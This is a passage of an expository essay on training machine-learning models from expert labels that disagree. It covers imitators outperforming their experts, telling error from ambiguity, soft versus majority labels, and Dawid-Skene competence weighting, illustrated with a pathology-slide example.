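Zhang and colleagues prove a version of Goldberg's result for machine learning. They consider a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. A perfect imitator of this expert will be more accurate than the expert at a low enough temperature, because the right answer is still the most probable one.

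The chess experiment had about a billion games available from the website Lichess. The models received only the written moves and results, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Lowering the temperature improved the models mostly by preventing blunders. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, a near-zero temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The model chose the chess engine's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

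A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger players' moves were less varied, and they measured less variety in the positions that came up often enough to compare. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. Shared errors could explain why the second model didn't surpass its players, but so could the limited size of the models. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

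Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways an imitator can outperform all its experts. Their simulated experts wrote about invented people and places, so the language model could not have learned the answers in pretraining.

In the first experiment, 100 experts each believed a random 20% of the true facts and had wrong beliefs about the rest. The model got over 80% of the facts right when it gave its top answer, but only about 20% when it sampled at the ordinary temperature. The top answer was usually right because the experts' errors were independent and spread over many possible answers. If 20 experts name the correct birthplace and the other 80 name dozens of different towns, the correct one still gets the most votes.

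On a yes-or-no question, the 80 would all vote for the same wrong answer. Asking for a specific diagnosis instead would let careless errors scatter across different wrong answers. It would help little with the misleading slides, where the same feature would probably lead most experts to the same wrong diagnosis.

**Following whoever speaks on their own subject.** The second route still works when most experts share a misconception, as long as those who hold it keep quiet. In the experiment where experts wrote mostly about what they knew, the model became more accurate the more strictly they kept to their own subjects.

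Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary but not sufficient condition for an imitator that samples its answers to beat both of two experts. The difference between the experts' accuracy on a case, multiplied by the difference between their shares of the training data on that kind of case, must be positive on average. This also holds when one expert is better on every case and supplies more of the data, but then the weaker expert's answers make the imitator worse than the better expert. When every panel member judges every slide, their shares are equal, so the product is always zero and the condition fails however much the members differ in skill.

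Abstention could change this. Suppose that 30% of pathologists always see through the misleading feature and the other 70% never do. If everyone votes, the wrong answer wins 70 to 30. If more than four in seven of the second group declined to judge such slides, the right answer would win, and a model trained on the votes would learn it. But people who fall for a misleading feature usually don't know it, so a panel organiser may do better to assign slides by subspecialty than to rely on members to know their limits.

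**Combining facts that no one expert holds.** In the third experiment, each test question required one fact from each of two experts. The model also trained on 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts, so that it could learn how such questions work. Wording the facts in more varied ways raised its accuracy only from 34% to 37%. Writing out the intermediate fact helped far more, because some expert could then answer each step.

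This route requires experts to supply pieces of knowledge rather than finished verdicts. Panel members could record what they see on a slide, such as the orientation of the cells or the size of the nuclei. A verdict alone can lose much of this information. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

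Kaufmann and Wittmann's review includes the same doctors, and modelling their overall ratings gained nothing (−0.01), since the ratings held hardly any signal to recover. But the successful formula took its weights from the survival times, which a panel without an answer key does not have.

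## Is a split an expert error or a real ambiguity?

Every slide in the example so far has had a correct answer. Real panels also vote on questions with no settled answer, and the votes alone don't show which kind a question is.

Suppose 70% of all pathologists would say a slide shows atypia and 30% would say it doesn't. This could happen in three ways.

| Slide | Why the vote is 70/30 | What a model should learn to answer |
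|---|---|---|
| Hard | The slide shows atypia, but the signs are faint and 30% miss them | Yes |
| Misleading | The slide shows a harmless change that 70% mistake for atypia | No |
| Contested | Everyone sees the same cells, but 70% use a definition of atypia that covers them and 30% use one that doesn't | Yes on one definition, no on the other |

The majority answer is the right training target only for the hard slide, and the 70/30 shares are the right target only for the contested one. How often the majority is right depends on the mix of slides. In the set of 100 slides, 30 hard and 10 misleading ones get a 70/30 vote, so the majority is right on three in four of those 40. If we added 20 contested slides, it would be right on only half of the 60.

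El Sheikh and colleagues' panel may have judged some contested slides, since its members interpreted a loss of the cells' usual orientation in opposite ways. But one side may also have been wrong about what the sign means.

### Error, ambiguity, vagueness and values

An expert makes an error when a question has a correct answer and their verdict conflicts with it. The error may be a slip, such as overlooking a group of cells, or a misconception that would lead the expert to make the same mistake again.

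A question is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable meaning and the answer depends on which one the expert has in mind. A category is vague if everyone means the same thing by it but it has no sharp boundary. For example, cell nuclei can be slightly or greatly enlarged, and there may be no exact size at which atypia begins. In a value disagreement, the experts may agree on the facts and the meaning of the question but care about different things, as some of the economists did on paying kidney donors.

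We can tell these causes of disagreement apart by asking what would make the experts agree. More care or knowledge would resolve a split caused by error, and a definition would resolve one caused by ambiguity. If the category is vague, a cut-off would settle the dispute, but only by convention, because we wouldn't have learned anything new about the cells. Experts with different values could still disagree after all of these steps.

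Experts may also split because they lack evidence. The question has an answer, but the slide doesn't contain enough information to determine it, so they have to guess.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws similar distinctions from 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who run or do annotation. It defines an error as a failure to follow the instructions, which is too narrow for a panel of experts, because a pathologist who follows every instruction can still be fooled by a misleading feature. But it makes a sound practical point about managers who blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them. Such widespread disagreement more likely meant that the instructions or the data were inadequate.

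### What five tests would show

The next table gives the likely result of five tests on each kind of slide. It assumes that experts miss faint signs by chance but apply their misconceptions and definitions consistently.

| Test | Hard slide | Misleading slide | Contested slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask many more experts | Still 70/30 | Still 70/30 | Still 70/30 |
| Ask the same experts again | Many change their verdict | Most repeat it | Most repeat it |
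| Ask for reasons, then check them | Some experts withdraw a slip | Most stand by their reasons | Most stand by their reasons |
| Fix a definition | Little change | Little change | The split disappears |
| Supply more evidence | Moves towards yes | May move towards no | Little change |

**Asking more experts** shows how large a split is. With 100 experts, the easy slides that happened to split a panel of five would settle near 90/10. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showing that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings, and concludes that it isn't just noise. But a lasting split doesn't prove ambiguity, because a shared misconception would also persist.

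Asking the same expert again separates noise from stable differences between experts. An expert who has a 70% chance of being right on each reading would repeat their verdict only 58% of the time, while one who applies a fixed definition would nearly always repeat it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies on two occasions and agreed with themselves on only 53% of atypia cases. So much of the disagreement about atypia is probably noise.

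Researchers rarely test whether experts give the same answer when they judge the same case twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported this test. There is no standard wait between the two readings. If the wait is too short, people may remember their first answer, and if it is too long, they may have learned something in between. Even a perfect version of the test could not distinguish a misconception from a rival definition, since experts would repeat both.

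### Asking for reasons and checking them

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, the task Kohli gave to language models, for 500 pairs of sentences. They wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose, which gave 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected every reason they had given for it.

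When the annotators checked their own reasons, they rejected 11% of them. This left 129 of the 878 distinct labels they had given to the 500 pairs without any reason that its author still accepted. Removing those labels raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Agreement reached 0.69 when a label needed the approval of most of the other three annotators. Some of the apparent variation was therefore error, but much of it remained. The average pair still had 1.5 labels after the self-check and 1.28 after the check by the other annotators. These figures come from sentences on which people were already known to disagree, so they don't show how common errors are in general.

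An annotator's review of their own reasons can conflict with a check by colleagues. In one pair, the first sentence was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gave 5 or 6 cents, but later withdrew that reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason. The withdrawal looks right, because the first sentence gives only the lowest price, so the check by colleagues would have kept a mistake that the annotator had caught.

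Checked reasons were still better than extra votes at identifying errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels in several ways by how likely each was to be an error, and scored each ranking by how well it put the self-admitted errors at the top. A random ranking scored 14.7, ranking by how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen the label scored 32.5, and ranking by the approvals of the other three annotators scored 46.5.

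The method's weakness is that it only catches mistakes that someone on the panel can recognise. A pathologist who learned from a textbook that a certain harmless change is atypia will give that as a reason and accept it again a month later, as will colleagues who learned from the same book. The procedure would then classify their mistaken verdict as valid variation.

Annotators can also discuss why they differed. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked the cases where both answers were equally true, agreement rose to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that each side accepted as reasonable. Plain error explained 2% to 21%, but again this relies on the annotators'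 own judgement of their mistakes.

### Rewriting the question or adding evidence

If a split comes from an ambiguous question, a clearer question should remove it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend small pilot studies to see whether disagreement shrinks once the instructions improve. But agreement after a rewrite may mean only that everyone is applying the same bad rule. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which researchers reached agreement through strict definitions, but those definitions put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

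Researchers can also reword a question without changing its meaning. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) uses this test on language models that had to decide what kind of check a requirement called for. It argues that if the cases were truly ambiguous, the models should all have been unsure. Instead, different models confidently gave opposite answers, and the same model reversed its answer when the researchers reworded the question. The reversals are good evidence of unreliable judgment. The confident disagreement is weaker evidence, at least for human experts, because two pathologists who define atypia differently would also disagree confidently. The paper accepts that some of the cases have no correct answer.

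When experts may be split because evidence is missing, the natural test is to supply it and see whether they still disagree. HealthBench, the set of physician verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, allows an indirect version of this test, because a separate group of physicians had marked which health questions lacked information or were unclear and which involved genuine medical uncertainty.

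| Type of health question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |

Splits were about twice as common when information was missing, while genuine uncertainty made no difference. Uncertainty had no effect partly because the physicians were judging whether an AI system's reply met a criterion, not answering the medical question themselves, and they could easily agree that a reply was right to mention the uncertainty. The comparison also doesn't show how the same physicians would have judged if they had received the missing facts. The categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most splits had some other cause.

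### One truth for everyone, or one for each annotator

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn the question into a statistical model. In its simplest version, each case has a single true answer, and four things determine whether an annotator gives it:

chance of a correct label ← true answer + difficulty of the case + annotator's habits + passing noise

The alternative version gives each annotator a truth of their own:

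annotator's own truth = shared truth + annotator's stable reading of the case

They fitted both versions to Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data. In the shared-truth version, the true answer was the label with the most accepted reasons, and any other label was an error. In the other version, a label was an error only if the annotator who chose it later rejected their own reason for it.

| Result | Errors against the shared answer | Errors against the annotator's own later view |
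|---|---|---|
| Odds of error on ambiguous cases, compared with others | 9.05 times | 0.68 times |
| Variation between cases (standard deviation) | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Variation between annotators (standard deviation) | 0.30 | 1.19 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better, because annotators stood by their answers on ambiguous cases even when others disagreed. However, they counted a case as ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label. In such a case, someone's label had to differ from the shared answer, so the ninefold increase partly follows from how they defined ambiguity.

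They also offer a test for deciding which version suits a new dataset. Annotators judge whether to accept each other's reasons, and the test estimates how much of the variation in those judgments comes from the case, the writer of the reason, the judge, and the pairing of writer and judge. If the truth is individual, they expect the writer and the pairing to matter far more than the case. On this dataset the case mattered more, with a variance of 0.94, compared with 0.02 for the writer and 0.23 for the pairing. The judge had the largest variance, 1.16, but this could just mean that some people are stricter than others. With only four annotators, none of the estimates about people is very reliable.

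Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, so their test provides evidence of legitimate variation but can't prove it. This matters for the misleading slide, which 70% of pathologists got wrong. If we take the majority verdict as the shared truth, the 30% who were right count as mistaken, and if each pathologist has their own truth, nobody counts as mistaken.

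### Do people disagree about chatbot answers by mistake?

Developers also train models on people's choices between two AI answers to the same request. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of such choices, one with 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, the other with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Not counting ties and weak preferences, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second, or just over 30% overall.

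Three of the researchers then classified the causes of 50 disagreements from each collection, allowing several causes per disagreement. The most common cause was length, at 38% and 44%. Unclear requests accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors for 14% and 24%. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) summarise these results in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, saying that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were pure annotation error.

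That summary goes further than the data. The "errors" in the classification are false statements and other faults in the AI's answers, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did. The classification has no category for annotators' own mistakes, so the study didn't measure how common those are. Preferring a longer answer isn't always a matter of taste either, since its length might hide a false claim from the annotator. The study does show that much of the disagreement has recognisable causes, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as random noise.

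### Eleven consultants, eleven models

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each had rated the same 60 records, each listing six drug doses and vital signs, on a five-point scale from relatively stable to severely unstable. Their agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

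The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. Half were from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255. A more powerful kind of model did not remove the inconsistency.

Some of these differences were stable. Two of the consultants applied their own rules consistently enough for a model to learn them well, but agreement between the two models was only 0.27. One consultant put 3% of the records in the middle category and the other put 37% there. Sylolypavan and colleagues think such differences may be valid and clinically useful.

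The outcomes allowed a partial check on who was right. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 at matching "relatively stable" to survival and "severely unstable" to death, while one trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose labels were easiest to learn scored 0.438. Inconsistent labelling therefore seems to have hurt the first model considerably, though both scores are low and 60 records is a small training set. The consultants had also been rating how ill a patient was, not predicting discharge or death, so a cautious rating of a patient who soon went home wasn't necessarily an error. Selecting consultants this way also would not remove a misconception, because a wrong rule can be as easy to learn as a right one.

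### Keeping disagreement without protecting mistakes

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as a goal in itself, because it reflects the range of human values, and should remove only clear errors such as misread instructions. When a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following courts, which issue one ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) makes a similar case about experts, tracing their disagreements to different clinical philosophies that averaging cannot reconcile. That is a good reason not to average them, but the philosophies may also imply different predictions about which patients will recover, and one set of predictions may be wrong.

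Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, warn of circular reasoning in which researchers infer from people's disagreement that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Kraus and Kroll try to avoid this by placing tasks on a scale, from counting words, where any disagreement is a mistake, to recognising political speech, where people have to draw on their own beliefs. But a single task can include every kind of split, as the slides do.

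A recent method shows how a mistake can pass for ambiguity. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, have two new annotators repeat a task that a language model has done, and use their errors to estimate how much of the model's error comes from the task itself:

share blamed on the task = human error rate / (human error rate + model error rate)

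In the slide example, one expert is wrong on 22 slides and an imitator that gives its top answer is wrong on 10. The formula would attribute 22/32 of the imitator's errors, about seven of the ten, to ambiguity in the task. But all 100 slides have a correct answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues choose annotators with relevant expertise to limit careless errors, but this wouldn't help here, because the usual expert training makes people misread these slides.

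Developers can reduce the problem by splitting questions that mix facts, definitions and values. For instance, recording the cells' orientation separately from the verdict would show whether pathologists saw different things or only defined atypia differently. The economists on the kidney panel could have judged cost and lives saved separately from whether payment is acceptable. A model could then treat the first as a question of fact and report the second as a moral disagreement.

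## Majority label, soft label or full distribution as the training target

Even with clearer questions, experts will still disagree on some cases, and the developer has to turn their votes into a training target. The method they use affects how confident the model becomes in its answers and how many cases it needs to learn from.

### Four ways to use a 3–2 vote

Suppose three of five pathologists say that a slide shows atypia and two say that it doesn't.

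| Target | What the model trains on | Target for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The slide once, with the most common verdict | 1 |
| Soft label | The slide once, with the observed vote shares | 0.6 |
| Separate votes | The slide five times, once per verdict | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Population estimate | The slide once, with a guess at how all experts would vote | about 0.57 |

A majority label gives this slide the same target as a slide on which all five experts agreed. In the 100-slide example, the panel splits 3–2 on about 22 slides, and the majority is right on only two-thirds of those.

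The population estimate in the table adds one imaginary vote to each side:

estimated share = (yes votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) uses this formula to judge how serious a model's mistakes are. It gives 4/7 (0.57) for a 3–2 vote and 6/7 (0.86) for a unanimous one, which is below 1 because five experts who agree don't show that every expert would. In the slide example, the share of all experts who side with a unanimous panel averages 0.87, close to the formula's estimate. But the share who side with a 3–2 majority averages 0.63, above the formula's 0.57, because no slide in the example divides the profession evenly. A good estimate therefore depends on the mix of cases.

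A model that averages over many similar slides doesn't need the imaginary votes. Adding them would train it to predict 0.79 on easy slides, where the true share is 0.9.

A single label can also follow a threshold other than the majority. Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, asked five experts to label the same 20,099 images of brain tissue for protein deposits linked to Alzheimer's disease. They then built five sets of labels, counting a deposit as present if at least one, two, three, four or all five experts had marked it. A lower threshold catches more deposits but produces more false alarms. Models trained on these combined labels nearly always outperformed models trained on one expert's labels, even on tests that should have favoured the single-expert models.

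### Soft labels and single votes

A developer can show a slide once in each pass through the data and draw one of its votes at random as the label, instead of repeating the slide five times. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this method has the same expected objective as training on soft labels.

If a model gives yes a probability of 0.7 on the 3–2 slide, its penalty is 0.36 when the label is yes and 1.20 when the label is no. With the soft label, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1.20, or 0.70. With a randomly drawn vote, the penalty is 0.36 three times in five and 1.20 twice in five, which also averages 0.70.

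Training on the soft label and training on the individual votes also adjust the model by the same amount on average. Each adjustment is proportional to the model's probability minus the target. If the model's probability is 0.7, the soft label of 0.6 gives 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, a small push down towards 0.6. A yes vote gives 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and a no vote gives 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, which average 0.1 over the three yes votes and two no votes.

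The single votes get there by a much more erratic path. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that drawing votes adds noise to the adjustments equal to

1 − Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of votes for answer c. This is 0.48 for a 3–2 vote, 0.32 for a 4–1 vote and zero for a unanimous one, so the extra noise falls entirely on divided cases.

They tested the consequences on 10,000 small photographs, each sorted by about 50 people into one of ten categories, such as cat or ship. They trained a model on only some of the votes, then calculated its average penalty (lower is better) against the full set of votes on new images.

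| Votes per image | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| One random vote per pass | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| All votes in rotation, one per pass | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better in every column, but the differences are small, and with only five training runs per setting, none remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Training on the full vote shares (soft labels) gave about the same penalty as training on random votes, 0.510 compared with 0.505, while majority labels gave 0.728.

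A likely explanation is that a powerful model memorises the distorted vote shares of a small sample, which is harder when the label changes from pass to pass. Two results support this. Single votes helped more on images whose few votes were least like the full set, although the relationship was weak. The advantage also depended on redrawing the vote often. Keeping the same random vote for 50 passes raised the penalty from 0.503 to 0.669.

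### What majority labels do to confidence

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse the choice between majority labels and all the votes mathematically. In their simplified setting, each case is a list of measurements, and a weighted sum of them, s, determines the right answer: yes if s is positive and no if it is negative. The further s is from zero, the easier the case. In the basic version, each expert independently says yes with probability

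1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The developer tries to recover the weights by fitting the same formula either to every vote or to the majority labels.

If a model is trained on every expert's vote, its fitted weights approach the true ones, so its probabilities match the share of experts who vote yes. Training on majority labels keeps the weights in the right proportions but makes them all too large, by a factor that grows with the square root of the panel size. The model then learns the probability that a panel's majority would vote yes, which is further from 50% than the probability that a single expert would.

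If 70% of experts give a particular answer on a hard slide, s is 0.85. A panel of five has a majority for that answer 83.7% of the time, which corresponds to an s of 1.64, or 1.9 times the true value. With 21 experts, the majority favours it 97.4% of the time, and s is 4.3 times the true value. Adding experts to the panel therefore makes a model trained on majority labels a worse guide to how much experts disagree.

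Cheng and colleagues also prove that nobody can correct this from the majority labels alone. If 83.7% of the labels for a type of slide are yes, they might come from panels of five whose members each say yes 70% of the time, or from single experts who each say yes 83.7% of the time. To tell these apart, the developer has to know the panel size and the formula that links a case's difficulty to the experts' votes.

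Majority labels also discard useful information. With m votes per case, the variance of the estimated weights (apart from their overall size) falls in proportion to 1/m when a model trains on all the votes, but only in proportion to 1/√m when it trains on majority labels. With a panel of 25, using all the votes reduces the variance roughly 25-fold compared with a single vote, while majority labels reduce it roughly 5-fold, so a developer using majority labels would need about five times as many cases to get the same precision. This is because a large panel's majority is nearly certain in advance unless experts are almost evenly divided. Only about one case in √m is that close, so most majority labels add little information. Individual votes are informative over a much wider range of cases, because 60/40 and 80/20 splits have the same majority but different vote shares.

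This advantage shrinks if most cases are close to a coin toss and grows if most are easy.

**When the model of the experts is wrong.** These gains assume that the developer's formula for the experts' votes is correct. If experts' accuracy rises more slowly as cases get easier than the formula implies, fitting all the votes forces a curve of the wrong shape onto the vote shares, and beyond some point extra votes per case stop making the estimate more precise. Majority labels keep their √m improvement because they depend mainly on which side of the line a case falls. Majority labels can be the better choice when the panel is large and the model of the experts is poor. Cheng and colleagues show that a developer can recover most of the lost efficiency by estimating the shape of the curve from the data and then refitting with every vote.

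"Wrong" has a narrow meaning here, because the theory assumes that every expert is more likely to be right than wrong on every case, whatever the shape of the curve. It therefore doesn't cover cases like the misleading slides. It shows how quickly a model can learn what most experts think, which under that assumption is always the truth.

Their experiments fit the theory where it applies. On 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, models trained on all the votes predicted individual labels better than models trained on majority labels and were better calibrated. The same was true on 441 photographs on which people were divided, from the collection Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used. On the full collection, where the labels were unanimous for more than 80% of the images, the two methods hardly differed.

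### Accuracy, calibration and unanimous cases

Most recent comparisons find that soft labels barely change how often a model picks the majority answer, but bring its probabilities much closer to the vote shares. Singh and colleagues found that soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the vote shares by 32% on average over three datasets. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and stayed about the same on politeness and difficult photographs. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for emotions in recorded speech.

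In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, models reached 73.1% accuracy with majority labels and 73.6% with soft labels, while KL divergence fell from 1.22 to 0.51.

The better match does not seem to come only from soft labels making a model less confident about everything. Label smoothing also lowers confidence, by replacing a target of 1 with something slightly lower on every case, however people voted. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared soft labels with label smoothing on 3,113 pairs of sentences with 100 votes each. Kohli measured whether the models were less certain on the pairs that divided people, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.49 for majority labels, 0.45 to 0.49 for five strengths of label smoothing and 0.64 for soft labels, so only training on the real votes made the models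 better at recognizing divisive pairs than training on majority labels did.

Kohli then repeated the training with fewer votes per pair. Five votes gave 85% of the improvement in KL divergence, but only 62% of the improvement in recognising divisive cases. Ten votes gave 91% and 74%, and about 50 gave nearly all of both. Adding a third of an imaginary vote to each of the three possible answers made ten votes almost as good as 100 for KL divergence, but did not significantly help the model recognise divisive cases.

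Soft labels can also do harm on cases where everyone agrees. *What Majority Labels Hide* compares training targets on 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, which three people each labelled as sexist or not. Soft labels brought the models closer to the vote shares on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The models were poor at recognising which comments were contested, so they became less certain about clear ones too. Soft labels barely changed the quality of their yes-or-no decisions.

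In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), the decisions themselves got worse.

In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, models detected emotions in text best when trained on single yes-or-no labels. Training on soft labels lowered their detection scores but brought their predictions closer to the annotators' vote shares. The single labels marked an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it, so an emotion chosen by one annotator in three would have a single label of 1 but a soft label of 0.33. This difference may explain part of the drop in scores.

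Tied votes cause a similar problem for scoring. In the speech study, soft labels lowered accuracy on tied clips because the scoring rule accepted only one of the two winning emotions, chosen by a fixed tie-break. A model that gave both emotions equal probability matched the listeners' votes more closely but could still be marked wrong.

The effect on confidence matters most when the model is wrong. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) trained three models on social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three people. The first model used majority labels and the second used soft labels. The third had a separate output for each annotator and averaged these outputs to reach its answer.

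| Result | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on posts split between hateful and offensive | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The three models were about equally accurate overall, but the one trained on majority labels was much more confident in its mistakes on divisive posts. The model with separate outputs was the least confident in its mistakes on these posts, but it also made more of them.

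Emphasising clear cases during training doesn't seem to help much either. Kang and Mussmann found that a simple model was wrong on 5.3% of online comments, but its error rate fell to 1.8% when they weighted each mistake by how decisively people had voted. Most of its mistakes were therefore on comments that divided people. Giving decisive votes more weight in training improved results inconsistently or not at all.

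Nearly all these studies score a model against the votes of the same kind of people who labeled its training data, so they can't show whether soft labels bring it closer to the truth. Handwritten digits are an exception because the original label records which digit the writer was asked to write.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had about six people judge each image in a set of digits. They then trained three small neural networks on either the majority labels or the soft labels from the same judgments, so that any difference in results came only from using soft labels.

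Soft labels that counted an "unsure" as half a vote raised accuracy against the original labels by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points on unanimous images and by 0.9 to 3.9 points on split ones. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between training runs. The new majority label differed from the original on only about 3% of images, so people rarely share a misreading of a digit. The result is therefore evidence that soft labels help with random error, but it is weak evidence about shared error.

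### What each target does to the experts' errors

Suppose a model trains on many slides like those in the 100-slide example and learns to tell the easy, hard and misleading ones apart. With soft labels or separate votes, the probability it gives the correct answer approaches the true share of experts who choose that answer. With majority labels, it approaches the chance that a panel's majority is right. The table shows these probabilities.

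| Slides | Soft labels or separate votes | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 0.90 | 0.991 | over 0.999 |
| 30 hard | 0.70 | 0.837 | 0.974 |
| 10 misleading | 0.30 | 0.163 | 0.026 |

The model's top answer is right on the same 90 slides in every column. On the hard slides, training on majority labels raises the model's confidence in the right answer. On the misleading slides, the five-member majority is wrong 83.7% of the time, so the model becomes equally confident in the wrong answer. Someone who sees only the model's output can't tell the two cases apart.

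On misleading slides, majority labels also push an initially correct model harder towards the wrong answer. If the model starts out giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the average push is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 with soft labels and 0.9 − 0.163 = 0.74 with majority labels.

Training on soft labels helps identify slides that the model may get wrong. If a hospital sent a slide to another reader whenever the model's confidence was below 80%, it would refer 40 slides with the model trained on soft labels, including all ten that the model gets wrong. It would refer none with the model trained on majority labels from a panel of five. Raising the threshold to 90% would fix this, because the easy slides still have higher probabilities than the rest. But with larger panels, the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1, and a model trained on a limited number of slides could no longer reliably separate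 the easy slides from the rest. Even soft labels can't separate the ten misleading slides from the 30 hard ones, because their votes look alike.

Singh and colleagues argue that the vote distribution is the correct target when people legitimately disagree. This condition holds for the contested slides but not for the misleading ones.

None of these four targets corrects the panel when its most common answer is wrong, because each depends only on how many experts gave each answer and ranks the most common one first. If 70% of pathologists misread a slide, polling a thousand of them instead of five would only give a more precise estimate of that 70%. To rank the minority's answer first, a developer needs information beyond the vote counts, such as which experts tend to be right.

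## Weighting experts by estimated competence

If a developer knew that one pathologist was right far more often than the others, that pathologist's verdict could outweigh several opposing ones. But it is hard to tell which pathologists are reliable without knowing the correct diagnoses.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the classic latent-truth model, which it applies to patient records. This statistical model treats the correct answer as hidden and estimates it together with each expert's competence.

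### The hidden answer and the error table

The model assumes that every slide has one correct answer, which nobody observes. Each expert has an error table, which gives the probability of each verdict for each possible correct answer. For one pathologist it might look like this:

| Correct answer | Expert says yes | Expert says no |
|---|---|---|
| Atypia | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| No atypia | 0.20 | 0.80 |

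This pathologist rarely misses atypia but wrongly flags one harmless slide in five. The model also assumes that experts' errors are independent given the correct answer.

If we knew the tables, we could work out how likely each slide is to show atypia. If we knew the correct answers, we could fill in the tables by counting mistakes. We know neither, so the procedure alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the probability of atypia on each slide, such as the share of experts who said yes.
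2. Fill in every expert's table as if those probabilities were correct. A slide with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a slide with atypia and 0.2 of a harmless one.
3. Use the new tables, and the estimated share of slides with atypia, to recalculate the probability for each slide. Experts whose tables look accurate now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

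Statisticians call this expectation maximisation, or EM. It looks for the tables that make the observed votes most probable. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure", but it can settle on a solution that is better than any nearby one but not the best overall.

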